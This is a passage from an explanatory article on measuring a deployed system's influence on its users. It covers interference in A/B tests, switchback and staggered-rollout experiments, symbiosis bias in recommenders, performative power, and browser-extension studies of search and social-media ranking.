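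An engineer can't learn the true response from any of these precautions, or by holding back random rows of the log. A better check is to hold back all the data from one policy, as Alomar and colleagues did with the video players. A trading firm could fit a simulator to its small orders and test whether the simulator predicts the impact of its large ones. But if the firm had placed its large orders only when it expected the price to rise, even this check couldn't separate the impact of the orders from the effect of the news that prompted them.

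## How can live experiments measure the agent's influence?

An engineer can measure the response on real people instead of guessing it, usually with an *A/B test*, in which a company gives the new system to a random share of users and compares them with the rest. But a small A/B test can hide the system's influence, just as the log does. If the route company sends a random 1% of its 1,500 drivers along Road B, those 15 drivers take 20.15 minutes and the others take 29.85. Road B appears 9.7 minutes faster because 15 cars barely slow it, but sending everyone there would add 5 minutes to each driver's trip.

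Larger stages would have revealed the problem before it did any harm:

| Cars on B | Time on A | Time on B | Gap | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 29.85 | 20.15 | 9.7 | 29.75 |
| 150 | 28.5 | 21.5 | 7 | 27.8 |
| 300 | 27 | 23 | 4 | 26.2 |

Between 150 and 300 cars, the trip on B gets 1.5 minutes longer, or one minute for every 100 cars. The gap between the roads shrinks from 7 minutes to 4, and at that rate it will reach zero at 500 cars, the stable split.

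### What an ordinary test compares

The small test fails because of interference between drivers. Write Yᵢ(z₁, …, zₙ) for driver i's travel time, where each z is 1 if the app sends that driver to B and 0 if not. The company wants to know the *total treatment effect*, which is the average over all drivers of

Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0).

An A/B test compares the two roads on a morning when only some drivers use B, so it produces neither of these situations. Testing on more drivers doesn't reliably fix this. With half the drivers on each road, B takes 5 minutes longer than A, which is the right answer only because both roads clog at the same rate. If B slowed by a minute for every 50 cars, the same test would show a loss of 12.5 minutes when the true loss was 20.

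Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose two similar holiday flats each get ten bookings a month. The website raises the price of one, and three guests book the other instead. The test compares 7 bookings with 13, but if the website had raised both prices, those guests might not have switched. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) reports that field studies have found the error from interference can be as large as the effect itself.

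### Groups, switches and stages

A company can randomize whole groups that rarely affect each other. If the route company gave its app to every driver in five of ten similar towns, the test would show the 5-minute loss, provided the towns don't share roads. But the test is much less precise, because 15,000 drivers provide only ten independent observations. If travel times in these towns had a standard deviation of 5 minutes for other reasons, the comparison would have a standard error of about 3 minutes.

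Online markets have no such obvious boundaries. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) used past data to group similar Airbnb listings. They then tested a pricing change, randomizing some listings individually and others by group. Comparing the two sets of results gave evidence of interference.

With only one town, the company could run a *switchback* experiment, which randomizes over time by turning the system on or off for everyone at once. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes platforms that treat a whole city as one unit. The design works best if the effects of each period fade quickly. Suppose drivers adjust gradually, completing half of the remaining change each day. A company that switched the system on and off in alternate weeks would measure only about 72% of the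 full effect, because the first days of each week would still reflect the week before. Ignoring the first three days of each week would raise this to 94% but discard three-sevenths of the data.

In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) studied systems in which past effects fade at a steady rate like this. Under standard designs, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long. If the company discards the right amount of data after each switch, the experiment needs to be only a little over four times as long.

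Switching less often gives old effects time to fade but leaves fewer comparisons. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls this trade-off central to switchback experiments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that a switchback can produce many observations but few independent assignments. In the road example, eight weeks would yield 84,000 trips but only eight weekly assignments.

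The third approach is a *staggered rollout*, like the stages on Road B. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, proved that a company can estimate the total effect this way without knowing who affects whom. They assume the interference comes from small combinations of people. The average outcome is then a simple polynomial in the share of people treated, so the company can fit a curve to the early stages and extend it to 100%. In the road example, the curve is a quadratic, so three points determine it. Trips average 30 minutes with nobody on B, 27.8 with 10% and 26.2 with 20%, from which the company could correctly forecast 35 minutes with everyone there.

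Extending a curve that far magnifies small errors. If the company's figure for the 20% stage were off by 6 seconds, its forecast for 100% would be off by 4.5 minutes. With stages of 25% and 50%, a 6-second error at the 50% stage would change the forecast by only 36 seconds, but more people would have to try an unproven system. The company also has to analyze data from the stages together. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023) simulated a rollout to 20% and then 50% of people and found that simple estimators that ignored interference recovered only the direct effect of treatment.

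### When both versions learn from the same data

Two recommenders in an A/B test can interfere with each other even if their users never interact, because both usually keep learning during the test and train on clicks from all users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. Suppose a new recommender tries unfamiliar videos, losing 2% of clicks on failures but gaining 5% from the hits it discovers. The old recommender learns about the hits from the shared data and also gains 5%, so the test shows a 2% loss instead of a 3% gain.

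Brennan and colleagues compared three remedies:

- *Data diversion* trains each recommender only on its own users' data.
- *User-corpus co-diversion* also divides the items, so that each group of users can see only its own part of the catalogue.
- *Cluster randomization* assigns people with similar tastes to the same recommender. Both recommenders still train on all the data, but each learns less from the other's users.

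In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, an ordinary test sometimes overstated how often people accepted a recommender's suggestions nearly tenfold. All three designs reduced the error in comparing recommenders. Under the main settings, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least. But co-diversion and data diversion give each recommender less data to learn from than it would have after a full launch, which may harm one recommender's performance more than the other's. Clustering avoids that problem but makes the estimates less precise.

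Brennan and colleagues also found signs of symbiosis bias in a real test, in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries. In the other countries, engagement with new content rose more where people had previously engaged with the same content as people in the treated countries. This is consistent with the recommender learning from the treated countries and applying what it learned to the others. They acknowledge that the evidence isn't rigorous, and countries with similar tastes might also have responded to the same new releases.

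Si proposes training both versions on all the data, but with different weights. In Si's example, a video site ranks videos by how likely users are to finish them and how long they will watch. The new version gives less importance to finishing, so it shows more long videos. Suppose half of the users get each version, but 60% of the views of a certain kind of long video come from the new one. Each such view then counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times in training the new version and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times in training the old one. Si proved that correct weights give each version the mix of data it would have produced by itself, with the least variance of any weights that do so.

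Si simulated 100 tests of each method, and another 100 in which both versions were identical:

| Training during the test | Average error in the new version's effect on the share of short videos | Standard deviation between tests | False alarms with identical versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 1.8 points | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
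| Weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Engineers often check a testing system by comparing two identical versions, which should produce false alarms about 5% of the time. The shared-data method passes this check despite having the largest error, because identical versions produce the same mix of data and sharing it does no harm. Separate training fails the check because the usual statistical test treats users as independent, although everyone in a group is affected by the same model and the random variation in its training. The weighted method did better on the other two measures, with false alarms of 9% and 11%, but it needs a better way to calculate uncertainty. Brennan and colleagues add that estimating how likely each version is to recommend each item may be hard in practice.

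### Measuring a platform's influence from outside

Some researchers measure influence for its own sake. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a platform's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by acting differently:

P = max over a of the average over people u of E|z_a₀(u) − z_a(u)|,

where a₀ is the platform's current action, a is an alternative, and z is an outcome such as a click. Testing any one alternative gives a lower bound on P, provided, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, that people don't affect each other. For example, an earlier study of search advertising found that showing an ad in the first slot rather than the second added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of about 21%.

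In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured Google's influence without Google's help. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before they appeared, and collected about 46,000 usable clicks over five months. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks on the original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On searches with shopping boxes, losing one place and having ads and boxes on the page together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

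Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, even after a swap. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep whichever of these orders it started with, so each order is close to a stable point. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though, because its first choice got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

The experiment assumes that rearranging one search doesn't affect how people behave on the next. The researchers kept the changes small so users wouldn't notice them. A permanent change might have a different effect, because people could learn to look further down the page. The volunteers were also people the researchers could reach personally, rather than a representative sample.

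Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used the same technique on social media. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, they rearranged the X feeds of some of their 1,256 participants for a week. Moving hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts down made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding more such posts made people feel 2.5 degrees colder.

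*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

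These effects are small, but the test changed feeds only on desktop computers, for people scattered across three huge platforms. Someone who writes angry posts for a large audience has no reason to change because a few thousand readers see a different ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction if a platform adopted the rankings for everyone, partly because creators would then respond. That is plausible, but they can't estimate the difference from their data because the test didn't change the rankings for everyone.

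Removing personalization altogether can reduce use without changing opinions. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users without personalization viewed 35 fewer posts a month than the control group, which viewed about 250. They also saw less toxic content, but surveys found no difference in political attitudes between the groups.

### Training on the measured response

A company that has measured the response can include it in training. It estimates the distribution map D(θ), then looks for the model with the lowest performative risk instead of the one that best fits the latest log:

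1. Deploy several deliberately different values of θ and record the data that each produces.
2. Fit a model, D̂(θ), of how the data change with θ.
3. Find the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D̂(θ)).
4. Deploy that θ, compare the result with the forecast, and refit.

For the route company, θ can be q, the share of drivers it sends to B. The stages of 150 and 300 cars are enough to work out the congestion formulas and the optimal split, which puts 625 cars on B. That is more than twice as many as the company has tried, so it would be wise to test 450 first.

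It could also skip the model and follow the measured slope. Between shares of 10% and 20%, the average trip falls by 1.6 minutes, a slope of −16. At the midpoint, an estimate from logged data that holds travel times fixed would give only −5.5. The other −10.5 is the term that ordinary training leaves out. Si describes a related method by Wager and Xu that uses small local experiments and a market model to estimate the effect of small changes to a system's settings.

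Following the slope is harder for a large model, because changing a million parameters one at a time would take a million trials. Varying a few settings, such as a price or the weight on viewing time, is more practical. A simulator can also use the measurements, as CausalSim did with the randomized viewing data.

### Slow effects, harm and steering

Some responses take longer to appear than a test can conveniently run. Stray and colleagues argue that their six-month experiment was long enough for users' behavior to settle, because people adjust to platform changes over about three months. But creators' behavior and people's deeper beliefs may take longer to change. The seven-week experiment on X's feed showed no effect on party identification, but the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift.

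Large tests can also do harm. The route company would have to cause the traffic jam to learn about it directly. In the earlier trading example, an order for 10% of daily volume lost about $6,000, and by the square-root law it would also move the price by about 0.3% for everyone else. Platforms may not tolerate the disruption either. Brennan and colleagues say that switchbacks are unpopular for systems like the one they studied because they require a lot of traffic for short periods. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that the European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because users noticed that the results had got worse.

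*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The platform made a random group of users more likely to see these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. Their late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended. The researchers conclude that the recommender had previously shown some of these users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that the campaign provided the missing data. The users' feeds contained more related content afterwards, which supports this explanation, though their own habits may have changed too.

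A platform can use the same measurements to avoid harm or to steer people. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models users who care about what others do but can't see how the platform chooses the posts they read. The platform can raise participation in a collective action by showing more of the people most inclined to join, or lower it by showing more of those least inclined. This result is theoretical, but a platform with good experiments could measure how strongly its own users respond.

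Outsiders would have trouble noticing the agent's influence. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that independent researchers can't see how platforms design and use their own experiments. Researchers can run some tests through browser extensions, but only on volunteers, and they can't test a change that reaches everyone at once.
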